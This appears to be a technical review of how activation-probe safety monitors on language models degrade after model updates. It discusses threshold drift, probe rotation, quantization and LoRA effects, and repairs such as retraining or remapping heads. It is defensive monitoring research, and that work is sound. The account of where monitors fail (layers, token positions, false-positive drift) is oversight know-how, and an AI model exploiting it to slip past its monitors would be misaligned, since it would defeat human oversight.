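The builder can make the repair with the same stored prompts by scoring them with the new model and picking a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. In all nine first-phase measurements, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It takes one pass of 1,000 prompts through the model, but the builder must have kept the prompts themselves, and they must resemble the harmless prompts the monitor receives in use.

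Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches as much as before. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset. In most of the other first-phase measurements, the share stayed about the same or rose. Training a new head changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002, so in most of these cases it would have been wasted work.

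A builder without stored prompts might instead adjust the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5% during the update, the adjusted monitors caught 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts. The additional harmful prompts pushed the threshold up because the monitor could still flag only the same share of traffic.

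### Why a rotated direction can still work

An update can change activations a lot without harming the ranking. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, using harmless prompts with alarming words, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-following model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on text written by its larger R1 model.

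For each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. In the successor models, this direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of prompt and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

Geometry explains why the loss is small. If the harmful direction turns away from the probe's weight vector by an angle θ, and nothing else changes, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 82% at 35 degrees. A probe trained on DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 reached an AUROC of 0.930, and losing 18% of that separation would lower it to about 0.886. The old probe scored 0.897 on DeepSeek's version and 0.908 on the base model.

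The angle was also a poor predictor of which probes would perform worse. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned about as much as the safety directions. A builder should therefore measure the monitor's performance directly on the new model.

### How realistic is simulated drift?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more alarming conclusion, but they simulated an update instead of testing a real one. They trained a logistic regression head to detect toxic comments from Qwen embeddings scaled to length 1, then added random noise to the test embeddings. With noise of standard deviation 0.02 in each coordinate, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. The head's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 0.8.

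This noise moves each of the embedding's 896 coordinates by about 0.02, which gives it a total length of 0.02 × √896, or 0.60. Adding it in a random direction to an embedding of length 1 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe.

Real updates can move embeddings that far. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between a prompt's activations in the base model and in DeepSeek's version, or angles of about 16 to 38 degrees. The old probes still worked, probably because an update changes the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, which largely preserves their order. The simulated noise was drawn separately for each comment, so it scrambled the order.

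Random noise doesn't fully explain a fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that the squared score is about 2.8 times the variance of the noise. If the scores are normally distributed, noise of that size should lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.80. They also added the same small vector to every embedding, which should barely change the ranking, and AUROC again fell to about 0.5. A fault in the experiment may be responsible. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their drift may not resemble real updates and that nobody has established how large drift is in production.

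A logistic regression head gives high confidence whenever an embedding is far from its decision boundary, even if the classification is wrong. Steady confidence after an encoder update is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is still accurate.

### When the ranking breaks too

Some real updates lower a monitor's AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 for four tasks and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA combined with quantization did so in 54%.

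How much an update hurt a probe depended heavily on the probe's task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful requests, and 8% for those that tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Smaller falls also matter at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the share of those requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Duan measured that share at a 1% rate both before and after the update, so resetting the threshold would not have recovered the loss.

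It is unclear why Duan found larger AUROC losses than Shire and Kim. One difference is that Duan combined results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

The choice of token may also matter, and Duan used only the prompt's last token. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes for a text's authorship to compare token positions before and after models were trained further. Probes trained before the update still worked almost perfectly on the text's own tokens. But at the last position, where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes did worse after the update in four of six model families. When this happens, neither a new threshold nor a new head at that position can fully recover the loss, but pooling over the text's own tokens might.

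Training a new head usually works, though. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated encoder still contained the information, but the old head was misaligned with it. New heads can even do better than the originals. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on the later versions of OLMo 3 than on its base model, whatever the number of labels. Probes were also slightly better on all eight of Tsatsos's successor models than on their base models.

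Sahoo and colleagues claim the opposite, that instruction training makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. However, they compared a base model with 0.6 billion weights to an instruction-trained one with 4 billion, so the models differed in size as well as training.

### Keeping the old head

Training a new head takes labelled prompts, a choice of layer and a fresh round of testing. Duan tried a repair that takes less work. It runs unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old head can use them. In the test, all 111 damaged cases either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, and many recovered almost completely.

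The mapping doesn't reliably restore the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting it. The rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one method and in 13 of 27 with the other. A builder who uses this repair still has to measure the rate and probably reset the threshold.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a head that can be moved between models. It describes each input by the angles between the input's activations and those of a few hundred fixed reference examples. The number of angles is the same even if two models have activation vectors of different lengths, so one head fits both. Moving the head requires only running the reference examples through the new model.

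On BeaverTails, a set of safety-test prompts, this kind of head had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model it was trained on and 0.864 on a different one. On Toxic-chat, the scores were 0.875 and 0.836. These heads also held up better than ordinary probes after updates to the same model. But Bakker and Louizos found that a transfer can fail even when a head trained on the new model would work well, so a builder needs some labelled prompts to test the transferred head.

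### Choosing the repair

A builder who has kept both harmless and harmful test prompts can choose a repair without collecting new labels. The builder first runs the harmless prompts through the updated encoder and resets the threshold if the false-positive rate has changed, then counts how many harmful prompts the monitor catches at the new threshold. If it catches as many as before, the threshold was the only problem.

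If the existing monitor catches fewer harmful prompts after the update, the next step is to run the original labelled prompts through the new model, train a new head on the resulting embeddings, and set a new threshold for it. After a small change such as quantization, checking the existing monitor first will often show that no repair is needed.

Some failures existed before the update, and neither a new threshold nor a new head fully fixes them. On DeepSeek's versions, Tsatsos's probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but the rate on the base models was already 29% to 42%. A new threshold could reduce these false alarms, but only by missing more harmful prompts. New heads trained on DeepSeek's versions with the same 450 prompts reached AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.87 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. These monitors need more varied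 training examples or a different layer, and if those fail, the encoder may need tuning.

### The cost to other monitors

Fine-tuning an encoder to improve one monitor also changes the embeddings that every other head receives. If ten heads share the encoder, the builder has to recheck the other nine, reset any thresholds that no longer fit and retrain the heads that got worse. The builder also has to recompute any stored embeddings before using them to train a new head.

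Duan's results suggest that it is hard to guess which heads can safely skip this work. Probes for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC after each of three fine-tunes in the repair tests, including ones aimed at safety. Probes for harmful requests got worse mainly after safety training and lost only 0.017 after training on privacy.
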